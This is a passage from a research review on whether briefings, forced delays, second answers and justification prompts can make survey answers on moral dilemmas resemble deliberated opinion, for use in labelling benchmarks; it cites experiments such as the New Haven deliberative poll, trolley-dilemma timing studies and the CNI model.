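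A bigger problem is that nobody checked whether the information-only group read the papers. O'Malley and colleagues think they probably did, because they had agreed to receive the material and answer questions afterwards. But the group's members had no meeting to prepare for. If many of them didn't read the papers, the zero result shows that posting people a briefing is ineffective, but is weak evidence about the effect of reading one. An online survey that displays the briefing just before the question might work better.

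The averages also hide a good deal of individual movement. O'Malley and colleagues measured how far each person moved in either direction on the eight questions that the papers covered. Deliberators moved further on seven of them, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, the sale of state assets and the return of student fees. On the other six, people who had only received the papers may have changed their answers about as much as the deliberators did, but in directions that cancelled out. The briefing may have persuaded different people of different things, or their answers may simply have varied from one interview to the next, as people's answers usually do. A comparison with individual movement in the control group could help decide between these explanations, but the paper does not give one.

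The two expert speakers agreed on both questions where the difference was significant, so the deliberators may have been influenced more by the experts than by their fellow citizens. The same experts wrote the information-only group's papers, so their arguments apparently had much less effect in writing than in person. *We the Citizens* therefore compared a briefing with a package of expert presentations, questions and discussion. A later version of the study, *Does talking matter?*, still reports an effect of deliberation separate from that of information.

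### The New Haven experiment

Random assignment removes the self-selection problem. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment built into a deliberative poll near New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. This was the first randomised trial of deliberative polling, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials.

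The researchers sent every participant the same briefing on two local issues: whether to expand passenger services at the airport, and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. On Saturday morning, half of the small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport while the others discussed revenue sharing. All 132 participants answered questions on both issues before they switched topics. For each issue, the researchers could therefore compare people who had received the briefing and discussed the issue with comparable people who had only received the briefing.

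On revenue sharing, the main scale ran from −1 (strong support for local control) to +1 (strong support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing). People who had discussed the issue moved by 0.313 towards sharing, while those who had only received the briefing moved by 0.012 in the other direction. The recovered share is −0.012 / 0.313, or −4%, which is effectively zero. After the briefing-only group had also discussed revenue sharing, they moved by 0.318 and finished the weekend almost where the first group did.

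The pattern was different for the airport. People who had discussed it moved by 0.168 towards ending the service instead of expanding it, while people who had not discussed it moved by 0.085, or 51% as far. But neither the 0.085 shift nor the difference between the two shifts was statistically significant. The data are compatible with the briefing having had no effect, or as much effect as the briefing and discussion together.

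Farrar and colleagues think the organised discussion changed views on the airport less than views on revenue sharing because people had already heard so much about the airport. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Most people had probably already made up their minds about the airport. J-PAL notes that other deliberative polls have also produced larger shifts on less prominent issues.

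The participants' quiz results suggest another explanation for the zero, which is that many people had not read the booklet or had forgotten it. The proportion of correct answers about revenue sharing rose by 40 percentage points among those who had discussed the topic, but by 6 among those who had only received the briefing, although there were just two questions. The morning session supplied the facts again, and it included a panel of policy experts as well as the small-group discussion. So the experiment shows that sending people a booklet did little to change their minds about revenue sharing, but not what would have happened if they had learned the same facts alone.

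### Guided reflection and online discussion

A survey can make people slow down and work through a briefing. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, tested a survey of this kind with constituents of two United States senators in 2017. The topic was immigration reform, and the 402 people in the analysis belonged to three groups:

- 198 people joined one of 39 moderated online discussions, in groups of two to nine, and typed their comments. They watched short videos, considered three approaches to immigration and said which drawbacks they could accept. This took 45 to 60 minutes.
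- 102 people went through a survey that imitated the discussion. It had the same videos and trade-offs, and they had to spend a minimum time on a page before they could continue. Nobody else took part.
- 102 people had access to the same material but could skip it.

The researchers put 41 questions on a common scale from 0 to 1 and pooled them. Compared with the third group, guided private reflection raised the pooled result by 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 5.2) and discussion by 5.8 (4.3 to 7.4).

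The 41 questions covered satisfaction with the session, whether people thought they had changed their minds, factual knowledge, emotions, trust in government and confidence in their own political influence. They did not measure where people's opinions on immigration policy ended up, so it would be a mistake to divide 3.3 by 5.8 and report a recovered share of 57%. Someone could enjoy a discussion and feel they had learned a lot without changing their position on any policy.

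Discussion's advantage was mainly in how people felt about it. It raised satisfaction by 10 points, compared with 4 for private reflection, enthusiasm about the issue by 9 compared with 3, and people's sense of having changed their minds by 9 compared with 5. Scores on the factual quiz rose more with private reflection (7 points) than with discussion (4 points), although that difference was not statistically significant. Knowledge matters more than enjoyment to a researcher who wants considered judgments, and on knowledge the survey did at least as well as the discussion in a fraction of the time.

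Dropout makes the comparison less reliable. Members of the discussion group had to attend at a set time, whereas the others could fill in a survey of 10 to 20 minutes when it suited them. A further 32 people took part in a discussion but did not complete the final questionnaire. The researchers weighted the responses so that the groups matched in age, education, party and other recorded characteristics, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured. If people who dislike online discussions were more likely to drop out of that group, those who remained would report higher satisfaction regardless of the discussion's effect on them.

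Minozzi and colleagues also looked for people who would have been better off reflecting alone, but found no such group. The overall advantage of discussion was 3 points among those who minded conflict least and 2 among those who minded it most; 2 for graduates and 3 for non-graduates; and 2 for white participants and 4 for others. These estimates have wide margins of error, and 81% of the sample had a degree.

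The mix of men and women may matter more. In a hypothetical group of four men and one woman, the advantage of discussion in the statistical model is 4 points for the men and 1 for the woman. With four women and one man, it is 3 points for the women and 1 for the man. These differences are too uncertain to rely on, but they fit earlier research in which people benefited less from discussion when their own gender was in the minority.

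### A written exchange in Germany

Maier and Bächtiger (2024), in *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, did measure final opinions. They asked Germans whether foreigners who had lived in the country for at least five years should be allowed to vote. This is a policy question, but it is closer to a moral question than airport expansion is, because it depends on what people owe one another as members of a community.

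In autumn 2020, researchers randomly assigned 286 people to three groups. The information-only group read three arguments for voting rights and three against. The second group read the same arguments and then a written exchange between a supporter and an opponent, and had to write a response. The exchange appeared to be between other participants, but the researchers had written it, and nobody replied to the responses. A control group read a neutral text about German elections.

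On a scale from 0 (strong rejection) to 100 (strong approval), the briefing alone lowered support by 1.9 points relative to the control group, and the briefing with the exchange lowered it by 3.0. The effect of the briefing alone was therefore 61% as large. Adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and views on citizenship increased the effects to 3.4 and 4.8 points, a ratio of 69%. These ratios are very imprecise, because each effect has a standard error of more than 2 points and only the 4.8-point effect is statistically significant.

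They also can't be used to calculate how much of the effect of live discussion a briefing recovers, because the second group never had a live discussion. The experiment is better understood as a test of what a short writing exercise adds to a briefing. The exercise seems to have added little to the shift in average opinion, but it did help people think of more arguments, about half an argument more per person than in the control group. The briefing alone did just as much as the briefing with the exercise to make people's reasoning more complex, meaning that they considered more perspectives and connected them.

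The two treatments lowered support mostly among people who were already sceptical. Of those who began on the negative side of the scale, 37% became more negative after the written exchange, compared with 24% in the control group. Only 8.4% of participants switched sides. Maier and Bächtiger interpret this as people clarifying what they already thought. In an earlier experiment they cite, university students who discussed the same issue in person for two hours did not become more favourable to voting rights either. That makes it less likely that support fell because the exchange was scripted.

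The final sample excludes more than a third of the about 450 people the survey company recruited, because some did not finish and others failed a simple attention check. Maier and Bächtiger take this as a sign that even a minimal design is demanding. The remaining respondents were somewhat better educated and more interested in politics than the population. A written task that drives away impatient respondents may change the sample as well as the answers.

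### Choice questionnaires and focus groups

The choice questionnaire takes more work than either of these surveys, because respondents rate every consequence before they choose. In *A comparison of techniques used to collect informed public opinions about CCS*, ter Mors, Terwel and colleagues (2013) compared it with focus groups on carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide and keeping it underground). Participants either completed a questionnaire or joined a group discussion. Everyone received the same facts about two specific projects or techniques, then gave an overall opinion of each.

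The questionnaire produced opinions that were more consistent, more stable and more confidently held than those from the focus groups, though the focus groups did not do badly either. This is the only direct comparison here in which the cheaper method did better, and it is a fair test of the two formats because both groups received the same information.

It is still weak evidence that the questionnaire gives the answers deliberation would, because all three measures can improve without opinions moving closer to the deliberated ones. A focus group also lacks the panels of opposing experts and the days of preparation that a deliberative poll provides.

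### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from the order of events. In the Australian jury and the Danish and European polls, the information always came first, so it could correct misunderstandings before the formal discussion, which could change only what was left. Had the jurors talked before they saw the reef, some of the change might have been attributed to the talk. Studies that measure the same people before and after each phase also attribute all change in the first phase to the briefing, including any caused by the news or conversations at home. The Irish and New Haven studies used comparison groups to address this, and in both the apparent effect of the briefing largely disappeared, except perhaps on the airport issue.

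Another possibility is that people take a briefing seriously only when they expect to discuss it. The jurors and the participants in the Danish and European polls expected a discussion, but the Irish information-only group did not. Landemore and Mercier use the same argument against a 2006 study by Muhlberger and Weber, in which information also seemed to matter more than discussion. But expecting a discussion is not enough, at least when the issue is obscure. In New Haven, the participants who had not yet discussed revenue sharing knew they would do so that weekend, and their opinions had not changed.

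Prior public attention explains some of the pattern too, but not all of it. The euro, the Bloomfield Track and the New Haven airport were well-known controversies, and much of the change in opinion on them came before the formal discussion. Irish taxes also had public attention during an economic crisis, but only the deliberators changed their minds about them.

The most convincing explanation is that people took in the information in some studies and not in others. The Australian jurors stood beside the road and questioned witnesses, so they very likely took it in. In New Haven, the quiz results suggest that many people learned little about revenue sharing until they came to the session. It is not known how much people in the Irish study took in. When Minozzi and colleagues made it harder to skip the material, people who reflected alone learned at least as much as those who talked. A survey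 designer should therefore expect very little from a briefing that people can ignore, but could hope for more from one that holds their attention.

No study here compared the final opinions of people who had clearly absorbed a briefing with those of people who had gone on to a live discussion, so it is unknown how much more the discussion adds. It is also not clear which part of the live event matters. Sanders tested whether self-selection, new knowledge, the quality of the discussion, pressure to conform, or the influence of experts, politicians and other participants could explain the changes at Europolis, and found that none of them explained the changes satisfactorily. If the experts who answer questions are what matters, a survey might be able to imitate them, but it would be harder to imitate a fellow citizen with something at stake.

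The recovered share may also depend on the kind of question. In the Australian jury, the information phase mostly changed beliefs about facts, such as whether the road was harming the reef. During the discussion, only the jurors' belief about whether they themselves stood to lose shifted substantially. A sacrificial dilemma normally states its facts at the outset, including how many people will die under each option. A factual briefing would correct little, so the recovered share could be lower than for a policy question on which many people are misinformed. A briefing made up of moral arguments might do better. The German experiment is the closest test of one, but its effects were small and it had no live discussion for comparison.

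## Time pressure, forced delay and second answers

People answering a survey about an invented dilemma have few factual mistakes to correct, but the survey can still give them more time to think. The designer can block the answer button for a minute, or let people answer at once and then ask them again. Most experiments on thinking time use sacrificial dilemmas, whereas the experiments on briefings dealt with public policy.

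### Sacrificial dilemmas and the dual-process model

The best-known sacrificial dilemmas involve a runaway trolley heading for five workmen. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one workman. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger, although both acts kill one person to save five. Psychologists call approval "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. They call disapproval "deontological", after theories based on rights and duties, though people can give either answer without holding the corresponding theory.

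The psychologist Joshua Greene explained the difference with a dual-process model. The thought of pushing someone to their death sets off a quick emotional reaction against it. Slower, deliberate reasoning, which compares five deaths with one, can override that reaction if the person has enough time and makes the effort. Flipping the switch involves no physical contact, so the reaction against it is weaker. The model therefore predicts that people will approve of more sacrifices when they have time to think than when they are hurried, chiefly in cases like the footbridge.

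Greene also draws a moral conclusion, which Dale and Gawronski (2022) set out and criticise in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*. Greene argues that emotional reactions are a good guide only in situations for which evolution, culture or experience has prepared people, which excludes runaway trolleys and climate change. On such unfamiliar problems, he says, people should trust deliberate reasoning and therefore the utilitarian answers that come from it. If Greene is right, making respondents wait would improve the labels as well as change them. But his argument works only if utilitarian answers do come from deliberate reasoning, and experiments on thinking time are one way to check that.

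### Answering in seconds or after a wait

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, were the first researchers to vary the time before answering directly. They gave ten dilemmas to 67 psychology students in Basel. Everyone had up to 35 seconds to read a scenario before the question appeared. One group then had at most 8 seconds to answer, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering. A second experiment, with 80 students, had no timer. The researchers told half of them to answer quickly and intuitively, and the others to think for as long as they liked. A further 34 students spent three minutes on a distracting task and then gave their intuitive answer.

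The groups differed on only three dilemmas, in which someone uses physical force on a victim as a means of saving others. In one, a passenger has to be thrown out of an overloaded lifeboat.

| Condition | Time before answering | "No" answers on the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 8 seconds | 3 seconds on average | 52% |
| Request to answer quickly | 4 seconds on average | 50% |
| Request to think as long as they liked | 12 seconds on average | 32% |
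| Forced wait | 3 minutes | 31% |
| Distraction, then an intuitive answer | 3 minutes | 31% |

A benchmark that used the majority verdict would label these sacrifices unacceptable if its annotators had 8 seconds and acceptable if they had 3 minutes. But the groups were small. The first experiment measured a difference of 21 percentage points, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 37.

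The table also suggests that the three-minute wait was unnecessary. Twelve seconds of voluntary thought gave almost the same result, and so did three minutes of thinking about something else. The clearest effect came from rushing people, which ordinary surveys don't do. Online respondents with no countdown may already be closer to the slow groups than to the hurried ones, in which case a forced delay would add little.

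Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, also found that hurried people approve of fewer sacrifices. They gave 20 dilemmas to 189 students in Illinois. The text scrolled up the screen at a fixed speed, which made it harder to decide while reading. Half of the students then had unlimited time to answer, and the rest had about 4.4 seconds, plus two more after a warning. Where the victim's death was a side effect and nobody used physical force, approval was 54% without the limit and 39% with it. The limit had less effect where someone intentionally used force on the victim, although Greene's model predicts the effect there, because the emotional reaction should be strongest.

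A much larger experiment points the other way. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues recruited 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the others had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The table shows how many approved of the sacrifice.

| Dilemma | Within 35 seconds | After 35 seconds |
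|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Diverting toxic fumes from three patients to one | 59% | 55% |
| Throwing a dying passenger out of a lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% |

On the switch and the footbridge, the people who waited approved significantly less often, the opposite of what Greene's model predicts. The lifeboat result is in the predicted direction. Averaged over the four dilemmas, approval was 3.3 points lower among those who waited, but this difference is not statistically significant. Its p-value of 0.10 implies that the data are compatible with a delay lowering approval by up to about 7 points or raising it by up to about 1. An average increase like the one in Basel is therefore very unlikely for these four dilemmas.

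A defender of the dual-process model can reply that 35 seconds is hardly time pressure. Tinghög and colleagues checked that a time limit makes people more intuitive, but they used a 7-second limit on a puzzle about the chance of drawing a coloured jellybean. Under that limit 34% gave the tempting wrong answer, compared with 18% after a delay. This does not show that 35 seconds was short enough to prevent reasoning about a trolley dilemma.

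That weakens the experiment as a test of Greene's theory but makes it more useful for survey design, because people who read a short scenario and answer within 35 seconds are much like ordinary survey respondents. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to comparing quick answers with answers given after a short forced delay, and the delay had no consistent effect.

Other results are just as mixed. In *Challenges for the sequential two-system model of moral judgement*, Gürçay and Baron (2017) compared spontaneous answers with thoughtful ones and found that the condition did not reliably predict whether people approved. Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) cut the time much further in *Extreme time-pressure reveals utilitarian intuitions in sacrificial dilemmas* and concluded that approval can also be intuitive.

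Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, list 22 papers on attempts to hinder or encourage deliberation, with methods including time limits, memory tasks, sleep deprivation and hard-to-read fonts. Twelve fit Greene's prediction and ten do not. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, cite five papers on the difficulty of replicating either the drop in approval under time pressure or the rise after a prompt to reflect. They suggest that the methods may fail to change how much people reflect. Greene has since accepted that neither answer reliably comes first, but maintains that disapproval depends more on emotion and approval more on reasoning.

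### Two answers from the same person

Comparing a fast group with a slow one does not show whether anyone changed their mind. The two-response design does, because the same people answer each dilemma twice:

1. They read the background to the scenario at their own pace.
2. They see a pattern of dots for a second or two and try to memorise it.
3. The rest of the scenario appears with the question, and they have to answer before a deadline.
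4. They pick the dot pattern out of several similar ones.
5. They see the dilemma again and answer with no deadline and nothing to memorise.

The memory task takes up mental capacity that deliberate reasoning needs. Together with the deadline, it is meant to make the first answer as intuitive as possible. There are four possible patterns, shown here with invented figures for 200 pairs of answers:

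| First answer | Final answer | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 110 | Approved from the start |
| No | Yes | 15 | Came to approve, as Greene's model predicts |
| Yes | No | 20 | Came to disapprove |
| No | No | 55 | Disapproved from the start |

If approval normally requires people to overcome a first reaction, most final "yes" answers should have started as "no". Researchers therefore calculate the share that did not:

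share already given first = (yes, then yes) / (yes, then yes + no, then yes)

In the example this is 110 / (110 + 15), or 88%. The other 12% of final approvers needed the extra time to reach that answer. Average approval falls only from 65% to 62.5%, although 35 of the 200 answers changed.

Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, applied the design to sacrificial dilemmas. The vast majority of final approvals came from people who had already approved under the deadline and memory load. In their first study, about 11% of answers changed from "no" to "yes". These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people usually have to reason their way to approval.

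However, the share can be high even if people's final answers have nothing to do with their first ones. In that case, it would equal the proportion of first answers that were "yes", which is 65% in the example. A share of 88% is well above that, but it would mean almost nothing on a dilemma where 85% approve immediately. The design can also understate how much people would change their answers with more time, because some may repeat their first answer to look consistent, and others may have started weighing up the dilemma while reading the background.

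In their second experiment, Cummins and Cummins used an earlier version of the design without the memory task. Sixty-five students answered within 6 seconds and then again with unlimited time. To test whether hurried people just say "no" to everything, the researchers asked half the students whether it was appropriate to carry out the sacrifice and the other half whether it was appropriate to refuse. On the most contested dilemmas, the second answers shifted towards the sacrifice under both wordings, so the hurried students were not just saying "no". None of the other groups of dilemmas shifted significantly.

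The two wordings also produced different results overall. Support for the sacrifice went from 46% to 45% among students asked about acting, and from 42% to 47% among those asked about refusing. Cummins and Cummins think the "refuse" question was harder to process. If so, the students used part of their extra time to work out what the question meant. That improves the data, but a clearer question would have done the same without the delay.

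### Which dilemmas a delay can move

Gürçay and Baron instead favour the explanation that both answers come to mind at once and compete, and that which one prevails depends on the person and the details of the scenario. *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* (Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo, 2019) tested this idea in three studies with 100, 80 and 284 participants. Every scenario involved killing someone by force or direct contact, so the emotional reaction should have been strong throughout. The studies varied the justification for killing. In some versions the sacrifice saved 100,000 people instead of five, and in others the victim would have died anyway.

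Approval rose as the case for the sacrifice became stronger. People reported less inner conflict when they called the act "totally wrong" or "totally right" than when they chose an answer in between. They felt the least conflict in the scenarios with the most compelling reasons for the sacrifice.

If this explanation is correct, extra time should have little effect on answers to a dilemma where most people lean clearly toward one answer. It could matter when people are torn, and the second answers in Illinois changed on dilemmas of that kind. Labels on contested items are also the easiest to reverse, since a two-to-one verdict can flip when one annotator changes their answer. A research team could collect quick answers on every item and ask for second answers only where people disagree. But people who are torn may also change their answers at random, so the team would need a comparison group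 that answers twice under the same conditions.

### Fairness, helping and punishment

Many moral questions in benchmarks don't involve killing, and time affects these differently. Participants in the study by Tinghög and colleagues also chose between keeping a small sum and giving it to charity. They gave it away 44% of the time when they had to decide within 7 seconds and 46% when they had to wait 7 seconds, but the difference was not significant.

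*The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* reports a preregistered experiment that compared time pressure with delay on two kinds of moral question, using 1,500 online participants. Hurried participants preferred an equal distribution of money to an efficient one more often than those made to wait. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, time made no difference to participants' views on transactions that may be efficient but that many people find morally repugnant.

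In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, people played a game in which they could cooperate or defect, and could then punish each other. Under time pressure, they used less of the punishment that supports cooperation and became more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened.

In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) used 30 everyday situations in which a person in danger needs help and the respondent is busy with something important. They gave 150 people at a Chinese university 3 seconds, 1.9 seconds or unlimited time to decide, with 50 people in each group. Those with a time limit chose to help more often than those without one. They based the limits on how long 40 other people took to read the scenarios, not to decide, so it is hard to say how much deliberation the limits prevented.

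These experiments used very different tasks, and some compared hurried people with unhurried ones instead of imposing a delay. Even so, their results make it unlikely that a researcher could adjust the labels for a whole benchmark using an effect of thinking time estimated from trolley dilemmas.

### Order and framing

People may judge the switch case more harshly if they have just read the footbridge case, which psychologists call an order effect. A framing effect occurs when people answer differently depending on how the same facts are worded, such as "200 of 600 people survive" or "400 of 600 people die". Neither the order nor the wording can make an act right or wrong, so these effects reveal a flaw in people's judgments even when nobody knows the correct answer.

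In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, enforced reflection reduced neither effect, even among philosophers. If reflection had made people less prone to these errors, that would have been good evidence that it improves their judgments.

An invented example shows why this matters for labels. Suppose 70% of respondents approve of an act when its scenario comes first in the survey, and 50% approve when it comes after a more disturbing one. After a one-minute wait, the figures are 60% and 40%. The gap between the two orders is still 20 points, even though the ten-point drop in approval looks like the result of serious thought. The majority verdict also now depends on the order, which it didn't clearly do before.

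Researchers can randomise the order and average over several wordings at almost no cost. This stops any one order from determining the label, but it does not make any individual's answer more considered. The average will still depend on which other scenarios the survey includes.

### Whether slower answers are better

Even if a delay reliably raised approval of sacrifices, that would not show that the slower answers were better. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, calls it a fallacy to assume that an answer must be right because it came from slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). Nobody can check that assumption for sacrificial dilemmas, which have no agreed answers. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys also objects to the assumption that one kind of answer cannot come from intuition.

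A rise in approval would also be hard to interpret. Dale and Gawronski compare two people who both approve of hitting the switch. One approves only because it saves five lives, while the other would approve even if it saved just one. Only the first is weighing the consequences, but both give the same answer to a standard dilemma. Extra time might raise approval by making people care more about the number of lives, care less about the rule against killing, or become more willing to act whatever the outcome.

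Separating these possibilities requires four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm forbids the act in two versions and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, the act does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. A statistical model then estimates how much people respond to consequences, how much they respond to norms, and how strongly they prefer inaction. These estimates can differ from what the dual-process model would suggest. For example, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that thinking about the reasons for one's choices increased sensitivity to norms but not to consequences.

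The form of the question also matters. People who do well on tests of reflective thinking more often say that a sacrifice is permissible, but Gouiran and Cova review evidence that they are no more likely to say it is the best or required option. In two studies (455 and 428 participants), Gouiran and Cova found that reflective people also judge minor wrongs more leniently, which helps explain why they accept more sacrifices. Researchers using a benchmark that asks "Is this acceptable?" could therefore mistake greater tolerance for a belief that people ought to maximise the number of lives saved.

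Some evidence links reasoning to approval of sacrifice. In eight studies with 4,204 people, Patil and colleagues found that better and more habitual reasoners approved of sacrifice more often, and not because they cared less about harm. But these differences between people do not show that a poor reasoner will answer like a good one after waiting a minute.

### What a short delay buys

A delay is useful to a survey designer mainly because it prevents haste. Very short time limits changed the answers in several of these experiments, and annotators who are paid per item have a reason to rush. Blocking the answer button for as long as it takes to read the scenario would guard against this. A wait of several minutes is hard to justify, because the students in Basel answered much the same after 12 seconds as after three minutes. Asking for a second answer may be a better use of the time, because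 it identifies the items on which people waver.

It is unknown whether any of these methods brings dilemma answers closer to deliberated ones, because none of the experiments included people who had discussed the dilemmas in a group. Without that comparison, we can't calculate what share of deliberation's effect a delay recovers. In the footbridge dilemma, approval was 25% among people who answered within 35 seconds and 15% among those who waited. If a weekend of discussion lowered approval to 5%, the delay would have recovered half of the effect of deliberation. If discussion raised approval to 45%, the recovered share would be −50%, and the delay would have made the label worse by moving approval away from the deliberated answer.

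## Justification prompts and accountability

A forced delay gives respondents time, but they may spend it waiting for the button to unlock. Asking for their reasons gives them something to do. Some benchmark teams already do this. Machidon and colleagues, for example, required their annotators to state the grounds for each verdict. Three different instructions can look alike here. The earlier charity item, on exaggerating one child's story to raise more money, can illustrate them.

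- **Reasons first:** "Before you answer, think of reasons that would justify your answer."
- **Reasons afterwards:** "You answered that this is acceptable. Please explain why."
- **Expected reader:** "Someone will read your answers and may ask you to explain them."

Respondents who look for reasons before answering can still drop a view they find poorly supported, while those who explain themselves afterwards already have an answer to defend. Expecting a reader may influence respondents before they write anything, and the influence may depend on who they think the reader is. Experiments often combine these instructions, so it matters exactly what researchers told respondents and when.

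### Written explanations and reasoning puzzles

*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) compared 18 conditions, most of them techniques for making people think more or less carefully. The study recruited 3,667 British adults online, about 200 for each condition, and gave them five puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 pence but costs 5. Because the puzzles have correct answers, they can show whether a technique improves people's thinking, but not which way it would move a moral judgment.

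| Technique | Average correct answers out of five | Median time for the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| None (two control groups) | 2.2 | 8 and 10 minutes |
| Forced delay of 10 seconds per puzzle | 2.2 | 8 minutes |
| Forced delay of 20 seconds per puzzle | 2.3 | 8 minutes |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 2.3 | 8 minutes |
| Payment of 20 pence per correct answer | 2.5 | 8 minutes |
| Written explanation of each answer | 2.5 | 13 minutes |
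| Short training on common errors | 2.7 | 9 minutes |
| Long training on common errors | 3.2 | 13 minutes |

The delays had no measurable effect, which fits the evidence that a delay is mainly useful for preventing haste. Written explanations improved scores by only 0.3 of a puzzle (0.19 standard deviations) and took respondents about an extra minute per puzzle. When Isler and Yilmaz compared the explanation group with each control group separately, it did significantly better than only one of them. An earlier experiment of theirs found a larger effect of 0.47, but other researchers have found that asking for a justification makes no difference or leads to worse choices.

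Payment worked as well as explanation and took less time, but a researcher can't pay for correct answers to moral questions. The training may have worked partly because it used similar puzzles.

People were also poor judges of their own thinking. Participants told to rely on reason reported doing so much more than the control groups did (by 0.93 standard deviations), but they solved no more puzzles. Researchers who test a prompt by asking respondents whether they thought carefully could therefore conclude that a useless prompt had worked.

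In another condition, about 200 people gave a hurried first answer to each puzzle, then saw that answer again and had to confirm or revise it with a written explanation. They averaged 2.2 correct answers, no better than the control groups. So explanations may help only when people write them alongside a fresh answer. The evidence for this is borderline, since it depends on a gap of 0.3 correct answers between two groups of 200 that also differed in time pressure.

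### Reasons after a decision

*Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence about moral questions. People chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then considered reasons for only the option they had chosen, only the option they had rejected, or both. They rarely changed their decision, even when every reason opposed it, according to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023).

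That might mean people defend whatever they have already said, or that they had thought of the main reasons before choosing and so learned nothing new from the arguments. Either way, showing respondents a page of arguments after they answer is unlikely to have much effect. Asking them to write their own reasons at that point could do even less, because people mostly think of arguments for what they already believe.

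Some people may maintain a moral judgment without being able to give reasons for it, which psychologists call "moral dumbfounding". Researchers dispute how common this is. When some researchers excluded anyone who endorsed a suitable reason offered to them, most cases disappeared, but *Reasons or rationalizations* challenges that practice. The dispute matters for surveys because people can easily endorse or write down a reason that played no part in their judgment.

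However, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) found that teaching people philosophy did change their views on moral controversies (*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*). Learning philosophy takes far more work than reading a few reasons straight after making a choice.

Reasons written afterwards can still reveal that a respondent misread the scenario or ticked a box at random. But a team that wants both snap and considered answers should collect them from different people, because once someone has given a snap answer, asking for reasons comes too late to prompt a considered one.

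### The CNI model

Kara-Yakoubian reported that thinking about reasons makes people more sensitive to moral norms. This finding comes from three experiments by Ng and colleagues, who used the CNI model. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the model in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*. It uses four versions of each dilemma to separate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

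Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, give an example in which a hospital director is treating a foreign volunteer with a contagious virus:

| | Benefits of acting exceed costs | Costs of acting exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **A norm forbids the act** | Give her a drug that will kill her but stop a virus deadly to children and the elderly | Give her the same drug to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps |
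| **A norm requires the act** | Send her home for life-saving treatment, at the risk of spreading stomach cramps | Send her home for the same treatment, at the risk of spreading a deadly virus |

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person goes by the overall consequences. If not, then with probability N they follow the norm. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I and action otherwise. For an act that a norm forbids but whose benefits exceed its costs, this gives

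approval = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

When the costs exceed the benefits, people who go by consequences reject the act, so the first C is absent from the approval rate, and the difference between the two approval rates is C. When a norm requires the act, people who follow norms approve of it, which adds (1 − C)N to both rates.

The calculation can be illustrated with the 549 people in Ng and colleagues' three experiments who were not asked for reasons. On average over 12 scenarios, 41% approved of the forbidden act when its benefits exceeded its costs and 15% when they didn't, so C is 0.26. When the benefits were greater, 83% approved of the required act, 42 points more than approved of the forbidden one. Dividing 0.42 by (1 − 0.26) gives an N of about 0.57. Putting C and N into the formula for the 15% gives an I of about 0.53, a slight preference for inaction. The published estimates of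 C, N and I, which come from fitting all four approval rates together, are 0.26, 0.56 and 0.54. A trolley dilemma provides only the 41%, which is not enough to calculate any of the three.

### Three experiments on thinking about reasons

In each experiment, participants judged whether the act in each of 48 dilemmas was acceptable. Ng and colleagues asked some of them to think about reasons that would justify their answers, and others to trust their first gut reaction.

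| Participants | C, gut reaction → reasons | N, gut reaction → reasons | I, gut reaction → reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 American crowdworkers | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| 249 American students | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.53 → 0.59 |
| 503 British online participants | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.59 |

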